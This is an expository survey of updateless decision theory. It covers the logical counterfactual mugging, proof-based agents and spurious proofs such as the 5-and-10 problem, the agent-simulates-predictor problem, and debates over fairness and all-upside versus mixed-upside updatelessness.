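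It is surprisingly hard to find one rule that makes an agent both pay in the mugging and calculate the digit before deciding on a plain bet. Slepnev considered an agent that cares equally about a mathematical theory in which the digit is odd and one in which it is even, and gives whichever answer has the best average result across the two. This agent pays in the mugging, but it also accepts a plain bet at the same stakes without calculating the digit, for an average of $4,950. Calculating the digit and accepting only if it is odd would average $5,000. Slepnev's remedy, which he called UDT1.5, has the agent choose a program to run instead of an answer to give.

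### A dilemma in which payers always gain

In the mugging, an agent that pays on an even digit is worse off than one that refuses. Chris Leong and the forum user Cousin_it independently came up with a variant, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which agents that pay end up with more money however the coin lands. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 on either result. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result.

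Leong extended this to mathematics in *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020). Omega tells the agent the 10,000th digit of pi and, whether the digit is odd or even, asks for $100. Omega pays the agent $10,000 if the agent's program would have paid if told that the digit had the opposite parity.

| Policy | Result if the digit is even | Result if the digit is odd |
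|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only when told "even" | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only when told "odd" | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |

The name comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Here the two players are the agent on an even digit and the same agent on an odd digit. If the agent takes its response to the other parity as fixed, refusing always saves it $100. But an agent that reasons this way whichever parity it sees gets nothing, when it could have had $9,900 by paying.

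Leong claims that an agent should pay in this dilemma and hence also in the logical mugging. A commenter under the post doubted that the second follows from the first, because someone could pay in the dilemma and refuse in the mugging on the grounds that paying in the dilemma is better even in the branch the agent is actually in. The commenter added that an evidential decision theorist can also collect the $9,900, as long as it thinks its responses to the two parities are sufficiently correlated. This agent pays for money it will really receive, as in Newcomb's problem, and gives no weight to a value of the digit that it knows is wrong.

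The objection seems right. The dilemma does show that an agent can't always ignore what it would have done in situations it knows are unreal, because Omega may reward it in reality for those hypothetical choices. But in the mugging, when the digit is even, Omega has no reward to give. Demski calls cases like the dilemma "all-upside" and cases like the mugging "mixed-upside".

The case for paying in the logical dilemma is also weaker if the agent can calculate the digit. Leong has Omega predict the agent's choice by giving its program a false report about the digit, and assumes that the agent can't calculate it. As in the ordinary mugging, an agent that can check the report does best by paying only when the report is false. It then gets $10,000 whether the digit is odd or even, $100 more than by always paying.

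### The case for refusing

Someone who refuses to pay can accept that a weak agent would build a successor that pays. They only have to deny that this is a reason for an agent to pay if it already knows the digit and never committed to paying.

A commenter under Slepnev's 2012 post argued that an agent learns different things from the two kinds of coin. On this view, an updateless agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds, and when a physical coin lands tails, the agent learns only which of those worlds it is in. The heads worlds stay in the collection and still have value. When the agent learns a digit of pi, it learns which worlds belong in the collection. If the digit is even, the worlds with an odd digit drop out, and the value of the policy of paying falls from $4,950 to −$100. The commenter wasn't sure how an agent should balance its earlier and later views of the same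 policy, but thought the answer here seemed to be not to pay.

This distinction is real, but the argument may also justify refusing to pay on the coin. Leong asks whether the coin could really have landed the other way. In a deterministic universe it couldn't, and Nesov already invited readers to assume determinism in the original mugging. The remaining difference is that the coin's other result is logically consistent, while the digit's other parity is not. Anyone who pays on the coin but refuses on the digit therefore has to explain why an unreal world should count only if it is consistent.

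In Demski's account of the mugging, the refuser has a simpler argument, which applies to both kinds of coin. The gains from paying go to other possible selves that the agent "does not even believe in any more", and whether there are any gains depends on the prior. With Nesov's stakes, paying is worthwhile if the agent still gives an odd digit a chance of at least about 1%. But once it has a proof that the digit is even, that chance is zero. Paying is worth $4,950 only if the agent should still give an odd digit a 50% chance, which the refuser denies.

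A participant in the discussion of Dai's problem tried to justify paying without appealing to impossible worlds, by pointing out that about half of all logical coins land each way. If an agent faces the mugging on 100 different digits, 50 of them odd, and always pays, it loses $5,000 on the even digits and wins $500,000 on the odd ones, all in the actual world. The reply was that this is a different problem, because an agent that knows it is in a series can pay because doing so earns money over the series, and still refuse if it is certain that it faces only one mugging.

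In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), Cole Wyeth objects that an agent bound by its early mathematical beliefs may follow "a stupid strategy forever" because it was once wrong about mathematics. This is unlikely with the parity of a distant digit, where even odds are hard to improve on without calculating. The problem is more serious for an agent that must apply the same rule to every mathematical belief it started with.

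Wyeth would prefer an agent that makes commitments using everything it knows at the time. He concedes that it might still bind itself rashly when it is new and knows almost nothing. His agent would also write a successor that pays if it thought about the mugging before it could calculate the digit, but it would refuse to pay if it thought about the mugging only afterwards. Two copies of this agent could therefore have the same goals and the same knowledge of pi but answer Omega differently, because one happened to consider muggings a little earlier.

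## Why can't a logically omniscient or proof-based agent be logically updateless?

Every calculation that favours paying gives some weight, usually a half, to the digit being odd, so an agent needs a prior that does the same. Standard probability theory rules out such a prior, and an agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities has a different problem.

### The prior already contains the digit

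An agent is coherent if its probabilities obey the ordinary laws. A coherent agent that accepts the axioms of arithmetic is logically omniscient, so it is already certain of every digit of pi. Suppose that Omega's digit is even. The agent's prior p then has p(even) = 1 and p(odd) = 0 from the start, before the agent has calculated anything. With Nesov's stakes,

value of paying = 10,000 × 0 − 100 × 1 = −$100

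value of refusing = $0

so the updateless rule tells the agent to refuse.

Declining to update doesn't help, because updating wouldn't have changed anything. Since p(odd) is zero, "X and the digit is even" is exactly as probable as X alone, for any statement X. So

p(X | even) = p(X and even) / p(even) = p(X) / 1 = p(X)

and an agent that updates on the digit has the same probabilities as one that doesn't. With a physical coin, an updateless agent pays because its prior still gives heads a probability of one half. A logically omniscient agent never had a prior like that for a digit of pi.

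A coherent agent could be unsure of the digit of pi only if it were unsure of the axioms that determine it. Those axioms also determine that 2 + 2 = 4, so the agent would have to doubt basic addition and multiplication. Some proposals for a logical prior instead give weight to mathematical theories that are in fact inconsistent.

The difficulty is older than updateless decision theory. The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed the theory of probability as personal degree of belief, noticed that the theory would require someone betting on a remote digit of pi to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking (1988), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, points out that the problem covers everything that follows from what a person knows, including consequences that nobody has a method for finding. Savage was concerned about the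 cost of computation, but in the mugging an omniscient agent would do badly even if computation were free, because it would never adopt the policy that an ignorant agent values at $4,950.

### The prior also contains the agent's own choice

To apply the updateless rule, an agent has to calculate the expected utility of each policy on the assumption that it follows that policy. Demski and Garrabrant note that an omniscient agent who knows its own source code also knows what it will do, since its output follows from the code. If it is going to refuse, then "the agent pays" has probability zero, and for any outcome B

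p(B | the agent pays) = p(B and the agent pays) / p(the agent pays) = 0 / 0

which is undefined. The figure of −$100 for paying came from reading the rules of the game from outside. The agent can't get that figure by conditioning on its own payment.

A little uncertainty makes the division possible but doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will almost certainly take a poor action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it assumes it takes the best action, the agent should conclude that it has been damaged and pay a large sum to be reset. The best action then looks expensive because the agent would take it only when damaged.

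### Agents that search for proofs

A proof-based agent avoids dividing by zero because it uses theorems instead of conditional probabilities. Slepnev described one in his 2010 post *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. As in Dai's theory, the world is a program, U, that calls the agent's program, A. The agent can read the source code of both. It looks through all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form

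A() = a implies U() = u

where a is an action and u is a number. It then takes the action with the largest u it has found. In Newcomb's problem, it can prove from the world program alone that taking one box implies $1,000,000 and taking both implies $1,000, so it takes one box.

The agent will take only one of its possible actions, so most theorems of the form "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff" have a false premise, and a false premise implies anything. If the agent could prove that it won't take both boxes, it could also prove that taking both boxes yields $1 trillion.

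Slepnev gives a sound argument that this doesn't mislead the agent. Suppose the agent found a proof that it won't take both boxes. With a few more steps it would prove that taking both yields more than any other option, so it would take both. It would then have done something it had proved it wouldn't do, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. If arithmetic is consistent, then, the agent can't find such a proof early enough to act on it. The agent therefore doesn't know what it will choose until it has chosen, even though it has complete information about its own code.

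This agent still refuses in the logical mugging. If its search is long enough to determine the digit, it proves that paying implies −$100 and refusing implies $0. If the search is too short, it can't prove a single value for paying, because that value depends on the unknown digit. It may still prove that refusing implies $0, which makes refusing the only option with a proven value. In both cases, the agent doesn't weigh the outcome if the digit is odd against the outcome if it is even.

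The obvious repair requires the agent to draw sensible conclusions from a false premise about pi. The agent would work out separately what each action would yield if the digit were odd and if it were even, and one of those suppositions is false.

### The $5 and $10 problem

Reasoning from a false premise can lead an agent to the wrong choice even when it only has to pick the larger of two sums of money. The forum wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal example. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 supposes that it will take the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger amount, so it infers that $5 is more than $10, and it takes the $5.

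Demski and Garrabrant give a formal version in which an agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to a better result than taking the $10. The agent takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. One would expect it to find no such proof. But let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. A long enough search will find it, and the agent will take the $5.
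2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is true as well.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own theory can prove this, because steps 1 to 3 use only the source code and elementary logic.
5. Löb's theorem states that if a theory can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. So P has a proof, the agent finds it, and it takes the $5.

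Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof contains no error, and P is true, but only because the agent acts on it. The $0 has nothing to do with what the world program would return if the agent took the $10.

An agent that tries the shortest proofs first will take the $10 here, since the value of each bill is very easy to prove, but this protection is fragile. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (posting as cousin_it, 2012) considered a world program that does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. A genuine proof that the $10 is better has to include the calculation, while a spurious proof that the $5 is better can skip it and stay short. So an agent could end up with the spurious proof just because its designer had it look first at actions that seemed likely to have short proofs. The post credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing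 the problem.

### Why the known repair doesn't reach the digit

The argument that the agent takes the $5 in the $5 and $10 problem depends on the agent knowing the order of its search. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, analysed an agent that can find out at once whether any statement has a proof. For each action, it goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove the action yields. Suppose that it checks $0 before $10 when it considers taking the $10, and knows this. If it provably takes the $5, then "taking the $10 yields $0" is provable because its premise is provably false, so the agent will record $0 for the $10 and take the $5. Löb's theorem again turns this implication into a proof that it takes the $5. If the agent didn't know the order of its search, it couldn't predict which figure it would record, and the implication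 couldn't be proved this way.

Nesov had already suggested a repair, which people call "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If so, it immediately takes that action. If the agent's theory proves only true statements, no such proof can exist, because the agent would make the proved statement false by acting. The agent therefore can't prove that it won't take the $10, and can't use such a proof to conclude that taking it has a worthless outcome.

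Benson-Tilsen proved that, for this class of agents, the only search order that guarantees the best result is one that checks the highest possible utility first for every action. This has the same effect as Nesov's repair. He was not entirely happy with it, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its code. He suggested that logically omniscient agents may have to do something like this, and took that as a reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty.

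Playing chicken works because the agent controls whether the statement in question is true. It can take the $10 after finding a proof that it won't, but it can't make a digit of pi odd after finding a proof that the digit is even. Playing chicken therefore protects the agent's reasoning about its own actions, but not about what would follow if the digit had the other parity.

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give an example of how a proof-based algorithm can fail when it reasons about something other than its own action. Their algorithm goes through the outcomes from best to worst and picks the first action that provably leads to one of them. They ask it to find the best action for a program that can output High, Med or Low, with values of 3, 2 and 1, but that always outputs Low. Arithmetic proves that the program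 doesn't output Med, so "if it outputs Med, the value is 3" is vacuously a theorem. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it picks Med. It doesn't make this mistake about its own actions, because a proof that it doesn't choose Med would lead it to choose Med, contradicting the proof. A digit of pi resembles the program that always outputs Low, because its value is the same whatever the agent does.

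Comparing proof lengths doesn't fully separate genuine consequences from spurious ones either. "A implies B" can be spurious even when it has a much shorter proof than any refutation of A. The post *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two actions. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10.

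Suppose action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 yields 5. Almost every mathematician believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 ought to yield 10. But Peano arithmetic can prove that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The agent would take action 1 only if there were a proof that doing so yields 10. Peano arithmetic could also verify that the agent takes action 1, and so could prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so the yield would be 0. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Playing chicken wouldn't help, because Peano arithmetic never proves that the agent won't take action 1. The conclusion that action 1 would yield 0 still seems wrong, even though there is no refutation to compare with the short proof.

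### Short, medium and long proofs

In the comments under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Slepnev built a model in which a proof-based agent does pay on a logical coin. The model assumes that the digit is too hard for either side to determine.

- The agent can use only short proofs.
- The predictor can use medium proofs, which are long enough to simulate the agent completely. A short proof shows that they are long enough.
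- Only a long proof can settle whether the digit is even or odd.

The predictor can therefore reason further than the agent, whereas in "agent simulates predictor" a powerful agent faces a weaker predictor. If the digit is even, paying costs the agent $100. If the digit is odd, the agent receives $10,000 provided that the predictor has a medium proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays".

The agent looks for short proofs that an action yields Y if the digit is even and Z if it is odd, then takes the action with the highest Y + Z. The sum weights both parities equally, so this agent can compare payoffs across the two parities, which the 2010 agent could not do.

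For paying, the agent can find both figures. The rules of the game give −$100 on an even digit. If the agent pays, the predictor can prove this by simulating it, and so can prove that the agent pays if the digit is even. An odd digit therefore brings $10,000, and the sum is

−100 + 10,000 = 9,900

or twice the $4,950 that an agent with even odds expects from paying.

Refusing could beat this only if the predictor rewarded an agent that refuses, which would make the sum 0 + 10,000 = 10,000. To do that, the predictor would need a medium proof that the agent pays if the digit is even. But if the agent refuses, the predictor can also prove by simulation that it refuses. Together, the two proofs would form a proof of about medium length that the digit is odd. By assumption, no proof that short can settle the digit, so the agent pays.

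Slepnev then found what he called a huge problem with this model. The argument against refusing assumes that the digit is hard to settle, which whoever set up the problem knows but the agent doesn't. As far as the agent can prove, there may be a medium proof that the digit is odd. The predictor could then refute "the digit is even" and so prove that any agent pays if the digit is even. It would therefore reward every agent, including those that refuse.

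| Agent's action | Digit even | Digit odd, with no medium proof that it is odd | Digit odd, with a medium proof that it is odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

The agent would have to rule out the last column to find out what refusing yields, which is difficult. If a medium proof could reach a contradiction in arithmetic, there would be a medium proof of everything, including that the digit is odd. Showing that no medium proof of oddness exists would therefore also show that no medium proof leads to a contradiction, and short proofs can't establish that. In Slepnev's view, an agent too weak to settle the coin is certainly too weak to prove that the coin is hard to settle.

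The agent pays only because it can prove a figure for paying, $9,900, and can't work out what would happen if it refused. If the stakes were reversed, so that paying cost $10,000 and the reward was $100, the sum for paying would be −$9,900. The agent would still pay, because it still couldn't prove a figure for refusing. In Slepnev's model, the agent therefore reaches the updateless answer without comparing paying with refusing, which is the comparison that justifies that answer.

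A participant in another forum discussion suggested that the fault lies in using a theory such as Peano arithmetic at all. Such a theory is already "updateful", because once an agent has proved in it that a digit is even, the agent can use that result in every later proof, and supposing that the digit is odd lets it prove any conclusion. Building updateless reasoning on such a theory may then be as futile as building it on probabilities that the agent has already updated. The participant had no idea what an updateless replacement would look like for first-order logic, the system in which mathematicians usually state such theories.

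### Guessing that the coin is hard

Demski questioned whether the problem would remain if the agent used a logical inductor instead of proofs. An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't have to prove that a digit is hard to determine. It can guess this from experience with similar calculations, or from the assumptions behind cryptography. People trust encryption in much the same way, because many capable people have failed to find a shortcut for certain calculations. If the agent has no basis for such a guess, Demski thought it would be right to take seriously the possibility that the digit is easy to determine.

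With Nesov's stakes, the guess can be very rough. Let r be the probability that the predictor has a medium proof that the digit is odd, given that it is odd. At even odds on the digit, refusing is worth 0.5 × 10,000 × r, or 5,000r dollars, and paying is worth $4,950 whatever r is, so paying is better as long as r is below 0.99. This agent therefore needs only a slightly more than 1% chance that the coin is hard, whereas the proof-based agent needed certainty. It would also refuse if the stakes were reversed, because it can calculate the expected value of refusing.

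Slepnev had expected the difficulty to survive the switch from proofs to logical induction, but he partly conceded the point. He wrote that updatelessness seems easy to build in if a logical inductor can quickly become confident that the coin is hard. The agent would think for a short, fixed time, choose the successor program with the highest expected utility, and run it. The successor would calculate the digit when offered a plain bet on it and pay in the mugging. Demski answered that an inductor's early beliefs may be bad enough to make it choose a terrible successor.

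Using probabilities doesn't remove the problem of spurious reasoning either. A commenter under Slepnev's 2010 post described a world in which action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. Suppose the agent's probability function gives 99% to "action 1 yields 1" and 99% to "action 2 yields 5". The agent takes action 2. Both statements are then true, the first because its premise, that the agent takes action 1, is false. The agent gets 995 less than it could have, even though its probability function gave high probability only to true statements. Garrabrant found the same problem in logical inductors, which set their probabilities through a market of simulated traders. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, he describes a trader that bets that an action would turn out badly. The agent then avoids the action, so the bets are never settled and the trader never loses money.

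For an agent's own actions, Demski and Garrabrant describe a partial remedy, in which the agent occasionally takes an action at random and sees what happens. An agent can't do this with a digit of pi, because it can't make an even digit odd. At best, it can look at how similar games turned out on other digits that were odd.

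## How can knowing more make an agent lose to a predictor?

In the logical mugging, an agent that has calculated the digit gains nothing by paying. In a related problem, called agent simulates predictor, the agent itself misses out on $999,000 because of its extra calculation. The AI researcher Gary Drescher proposed the problem in April 2010, drawing on versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Dai and others had discussed. Slepnev posted it on LessWrong in 2011 with a formal version.

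The setup is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has much less computing power than the agent. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions, because it can't run the agent's program. The agent can run the predictor's program, and so find out whether the opaque box is full. Once it knows, it treats the contents as fixed. Taking both boxes then yields $1,000 more than taking one, whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent takes both.

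Without simulating anything, the predictor can work out that the agent will take both boxes. It only needs to know that the agent will discover the prediction and then choose as if the prediction couldn't have been different, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A simple agent that can't simulate anyone and always takes only the opaque box gets $1,000,000, because its choice is easy to predict.

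The events in the problem are consistent, since the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes and the agent does. One reader objected that the problem contradicts itself, because the predictor has to foresee the agent's choice while the agent assumes that the prediction doesn't depend on that choice. The agent's assumption seems wrong, even though the agent reached it by correctly computing a true fact.

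### The formal version

Slepnev gave the agent more computing time and the predictor stronger axioms. Suppose the agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, much like the agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. It looks first for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and it takes the first action it finds this way. The predictor searches for proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but only for much shorter ones. It fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

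1. The agent has time to go through the predictor's whole search, so it can prove what the predictor did.
2. If the predictor filled the box, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. This is the highest figure on its list, so it takes both.
3. If the predictor left the box empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields $0. It takes both again.
4. The predictor can't run the agent's enormous search, but it can follow steps 1 to 3, which are short. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, so the predictor can also rule out the agent being led astray by a spurious proof.
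5. The predictor therefore proves that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.

Swapping the two advantages reverses the result. If the agent has ZFC and a short search, and the predictor has Peano arithmetic and an unlimited search, the agent can no longer run the predictor. But it can prove that the predictor is never wrong and has enough time to simulate the agent completely, so the opaque box will be full if and only if the agent takes one box. It finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and takes one box. It does this without knowing what the prediction is, whereas the agent that loses knows the prediction but can't prove that it had to be right.

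Some people concluded that the losing agent is right to take both boxes, because its own theory gives it no grounds for trusting the predictor. Supplying those grounds isn't simple, because two theories of this kind that each proved the other consistent would both be inconsistent, by a version of Gödel's second theorem. Only one side can therefore trust the other in this way. Even so, the agent's reasoning looks lopsided, because it proves that taking one box yields $0, when any agent the predictor could foresee taking one box would have received $1,000,000.

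### The prediction as an observation

The agent's simulation has the same effect as making the opaque box transparent. In the comments under *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014), the forum user lackofcheese used this to write the problem as a choice between four policies. Each policy sets one response for when the simulation shows a full box and one for when it shows an empty box.

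| If the simulation shows a full box | If it shows an empty box | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000 or $1,000, as either prediction would be correct |
| Take both | Take one | $1,001,000 or $0, as neither prediction would be correct |

The first policy is the best unless the predictor almost always fills the box for an agent that does the opposite of the prediction, which would be very odd. If the predictor fills the box for such an agent with probability y, the last policy is worth $1,001,000 × y, which exceeds $1,000,000 only if y is above about 0.999. If the predictor leaves the box empty when it can't prove anything, y is zero.

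An agent that follows the first policy always finds a full box, and it leaves the $1,000 behind even though it has proved that taking it would be safe. The logical mugging calls for the same kind of restraint, because the prediction is the result of a calculation and the agent has to choose as if it had not done that calculation.

Slepnev was not satisfied with the diagram behind this table and thought that logical uncertainty had to be "tackled head on". Anyone can read the best policy off the table, but an agent given only two pieces of source code has to work out that the prediction belongs in the table as an observation. Lackofcheese agreed that a theory is needed to explain why the diagram should look like this.

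### A bargaining game

A person can use the same weakness against a stronger opponent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game between a human and an updateless agent that can fully simulate the human. Each writes down an integer from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human doesn't understand the agent in detail but has heard that it is very good at predicting people, so the human writes 9, confident that the agent will predict this and adapt. The agent does predict it, and because any number above 1 would leave it with nothing, it writes 1. The agent gets $1 and the human gets $9.

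The human only needed to know that the agent would give the best reply to whatever the human wrote, and didn't have to simulate it. If the agent always wrote 5 and the human knew this, the human would do best to write 5 too, and the agent would get $5. But an agent that has already simulated a human writing 9 can see that insisting on 5 would cost it a dollar.

Bargaining is harder than the box problem in one respect. The predictor has no stake in the boxes, so one policy clearly does best against it. In the number game, every dollar the agent gains by being stubborn comes from the human, who may be stubborn too, and if both insist on 9, both get nothing.

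### Can the agent ignore what it has computed?

One suggested repair penalizes long proofs. A reader of Slepnev's post asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof beyond a certain length leads to only $1,000. If each proof could use its own length as a premise, the agent would see that the long proofs lead to a small payoff and would choose a shorter one that leads to $1,000,000. Slepnev wanted a decision theory that would do this automatically when appropriate, but the agent in his formal version doesn't. It acts on the best theorem it finds and has no rule for rejecting a theorem because of how much work it took to prove.

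Someone else in the discussion pointed out that finding the long proof does no damage, because the agent could run the simulation and then ignore the result, as long as the predictor could tell in advance that it would. This seems right. A length penalty therefore has to make the agent use reasoning short enough for the predictor to follow when it decides which calculations to ignore. If the agent needs a long calculation to find out how much the predictor can compute, the predictor can't follow that decision.

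Another repair, proposed by Lackofcheese, is to have the predictor search only for proofs that the agent takes one box, and fill the opaque box exactly when it finds one. This settles what happens when the predictor can't prove anything, which some versions of the problem leave open. It also makes the predictor resemble FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots with enough time to search cooperate with each other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The statement "both cooperate" therefore follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem it is provable.

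Slepnev answered that the agent would still take both boxes. For the FairBot argument to work, the agent must also search in only one direction, for example by taking one box whenever it can prove that the opaque box is full. His agent compares the payoffs of both actions, so when it finds that the box is full, it also finds that taking both yields $1,001,000. An agent that did search in one direction would get the $1,000,000, but only because its designer had left out the comparison that leads Slepnev's agent to take both boxes. It would also do badly if it used the same rule in a problem where the contents of the boxes were unrelated to its choice.

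Nesov suggested that the agent might decide quickly, using a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor has a chance to work out what the agent will do. Slepnev thought this might yield a nice solution some day but didn't know how to formalise it in general.

A variant of the problem tests this idea by requiring the agent to output a correct simulation of the predictor along with its choice, so the agent can't simply decline to simulate. It could still commit to taking one box before running the simulation. The predictor would follow the agent's reasoning as far as the commitment and prove that nothing the agent computed later would change it. To commit first, the agent has to settle one part of its output before it knows the other. It also has to trust a later stage of its own program to finish the simulation correctly, which is difficult for a proof-based agent to establish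 about itself.

An agent that plays many rounds might also learn to keep its thinking simple. Suppose the predictor can simulate the agent only when the agent runs no programs that need a lot of computation. The agent can then learn from experience that when it runs no such programs and takes one box, that box is full. But this depends on there being later rounds that the agent cares about. If the predictor relies only on past behaviour, an agent that cares little about the future should take both boxes in the first round. If everyone knows which round is the last, the agent has no reason to protect its reputation in that round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn.

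Even in a last round, an agent does better if the predictor can foresee that it will take one box than if it takes both. An agent with time to think could practise on smaller problems of the same kind, notice that settling some choices early gives better results, and do so while the predictor can still follow its reasoning, though it might notice too late. Policy selection is an approach to this problem that lets an early stage of reasoning choose for later ones.

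### Is the problem fair?

In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* (2018), Leong asked whether losing money here should count against a decision theory. He was inclined to call Newcomb's problem fair, since Omega responds only to what the agent decides. But he doubted that this defence covers agent simulates predictor, where the predictor can foresee only the choices of agents with simple enough algorithms.

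Suppose two programs always take one box. The first contains only that instruction, while the second reaches the same choice after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. The predictor fills the box for the first program and leaves it empty for the second, although they behave identically. This makes the problem unfair by the usual definition, so the theorem about updateless agents and self-modification doesn't apply, and an agent that expects the problem may well want to replace itself with something simpler.

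Slepnev agreed that the problem doesn't seem fair in spirit. He had defined three roughly equivalent classes of fair problem for updateless decision theory: games with a single player, programs with access to a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines at once whether any program will ever stop. With one, limits on computing time hardly matter, so it's not surprising that a problem about unequal computing time doesn't fit these classes. He had not managed to define a fair class for programs without oracles, and called this an open question.

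Another participant defended the problem by imagining a long series of instances, each with more computing power than the last. In every instance, the agent and the predictor can both simulate everything that happened earlier, and the predictor is a logical inductor. If the agent keeps following the same policy, the predictor will eventually learn it however the agent's code is written, and from then on only the policy matters. This is a good defence of the series, but it doesn't show that a single instance is fair, because an early prediction can still depend on how hard the agent's code is to read.

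A problem can also meet the usual standard of fairness, that payoffs depend only on actions, and still seem rigged. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, which the forum user Diffractor posted in 2018, discusses an "evil problem" due to another user, drnickbone. There are two boxes, and the agent may take one. Omega works out which box one particular decision theory, say Alice's, would choose, and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is also shiny and worth $10 as an ornament. Alice can tell that she will never find the money, so she takes the shiny box and earns $10. Followers of every other theory can take the plain box and earn $1,000. Two agents that take the same box always get the same amount, so the problem meets the standard, even though Omega has clearly singled out one theory. If Omega instead bases its prediction on the theory of whoever is choosing, nobody can earn more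 than $10.

Dai asked why anyone should want a definition of fairness that excludes the agent-simulates-predictor problem, since it reflects something about real bargaining and doesn't look impossible to solve. Leong suspected that a theory that did well on it would do badly on other problems. Dai replied that one could combine a theory for such problems with a theory for the others, using a first stage to recognise which kind the agent faces. He had sketched a theory that he thought did better than his 2010 version, though it was less elegant than he had hoped.

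Dai's reply seems to answer Leong's worry only if the first stage is easy to predict. An agent that needs a long calculation to recognise the problem is no better off than before. Leong still saw a use for classes of fair problems, because studying one class had led to causal decision theory and studying another to one of its rivals. Dai was concerned with the problems that agents will actually face, and calling this problem unfair doesn't help an agent that has to bargain with somebody slower than itself.

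### Who gets the money?

Demski's post *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes this problem from the mugging by who benefits. In agent simulates predictor, the agent that chooses also collects the gain. When it decides, it expects more money if it chooses as its earlier self would have wanted. Demski calls this all-upside updatelessness. The mugging is mixed-upside, because paying can benefit only a possible self that the agent no longer believes in.

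Let a be the probability that the predictor correctly foresees the agent's policy. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000 × a, and taking both is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − a), so taking one box is better whenever a is above 0.5005. This choice requires the agent to judge how accurate the predictor is, which is an ordinary question about the actual world. To justify paying in the mugging, however, the agent has to keep giving weight to a value of the digit that it has proved wrong.

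A commenter thought that the gains go to a different possible self in both problems. An agent that has found the opaque box empty doesn't get $1,000,000 by taking it, but a policy of taking one box even then ensures that a reliable predictor never puts the agent in that situation. In the mugging, the agent who is asked for $100 exists whatever it decides. Demski accepted this description and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. A commitment in an all-upside case rules out some possible worlds and is certain to improve matters, while in a mixed-upside case it is a gamble. Demski also called the all-upside kind "updatelessness without uncertainty", since the agent only has to recognise the better strategy and doesn't have to trade one possible world against another.

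This makes all-upside problems a more attractive research target. It is hard to say what prior an agent really had about mathematics, and a choice that is good under any reasonable prior avoids the question. Demski thought it plausible that the two kinds of problem need separate mechanisms, one with strong guarantees for all-upside problems and a messier compromise for the rest. He doubted that any natural theory would handle the mugging but fail on all-upside problems.

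Slepnev objected that studying half-updateless theories is a waste of time, because a self-modifying AI that foresaw a mugging would soon replace them. Demski answered that full updatelessness may be impossible to combine with logical induction. If so, researchers would have to find a weaker theory that is still reflectively consistent, or give up reflective consistency and look for another way to get its benefits.

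### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory is Demski's example of a theory that has the first kind of updatelessness without the second. Researchers developed it in late 2016 in response to problems with agents based on logical inductors. Some of these agents learn what each action yields by occasionally acting at random, but in the agent simulates predictor problem, the weak predictor can't foresee these random actions. Whenever the agent happens to take one box, it finds the box empty, so it learns that taking both always pays $1,000 more.

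Asymptotic decision theory compares whole models of the world. Each model is a function e that takes a way of choosing as input and returns a payoff. If the predictor examines the agent, the model uses the same input twice, for the agent's action and for the prediction. U is the actual payoff, and E is the logical inductor's current expectation. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes three steps that the agent takes in each round.

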